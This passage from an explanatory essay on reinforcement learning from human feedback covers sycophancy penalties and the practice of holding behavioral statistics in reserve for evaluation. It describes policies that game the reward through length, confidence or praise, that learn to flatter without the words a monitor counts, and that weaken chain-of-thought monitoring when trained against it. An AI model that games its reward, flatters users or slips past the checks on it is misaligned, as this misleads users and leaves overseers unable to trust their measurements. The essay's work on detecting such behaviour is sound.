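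Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement score from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection. It is still unknown whether the smallest possible penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

Even with a perfect penalty on increased agreement, the policy might still gain reward through length, confidence or praise. The penalty also leaves existing agreement in place, which matters because much of the sycophancy in the open models that Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested was there before preference training. And once the penalty holds agreement at its starting level, a steady agreement rate is no longer evidence against over-optimization.

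### Keeping some statistics in reserve

One response is to keep some statistics out of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay mainly about monitoring a model's written reasoning, argues that proxies for good behavior are much more useful for evaluation if the model hasn't been trained on them. It suggests deciding which to train on and which to hold back.

A developer could divide behavioral statistics into three groups. The first contains statistics that the reward penalizes, such as length. The second contains those that help choose checkpoints and settings. The third is a reserve that the developer checks only on a few final candidates. If a reserve statistic leads the developer to reject a candidate, it has started to influence which runs survive, so it should move to the second group and a new one should replace it. Tests of refusals and agreement also need reserve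 prompts, because a policy can improve on familiar prompts without changing much elsewhere.

Rotation is meant to stop developers from choosing hundreds of runs by the same few numbers. A reserve should also catch some of the shifts that a penalty causes, such as the rise in flattery in the four-type example.

A statistic can lose its independence even if nobody uses it directly to steer training. A length penalty, for example, also lowers the number of hedges per response, so a low count may only reflect shorter responses. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can easily put pressure on held-out properties by accident. Before relying on a held-out statistic, developers should check how strongly it correlates with the ones they penalize or select on.

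A larger reserve also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent statistics that each go off in 5% of healthy runs, 64% of healthy runs will trigger at least one. As with the word searches, stricter thresholds would prevent this but miss small changes. The developer could instead accept more false alarms and grade some responses after each alarm, but grading would then become the largest part of the work.

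Statistics held in reserve can't reveal a flaw that none of them measure, such as the goblin habit before anyone had noticed it. The reward can also still influence a statistic that is held back. If the reward model already gives lower scores to responses with words such as "brilliant", a policy can learn to flatter without them, and a reserve count of those words would fall as the flattery increased.
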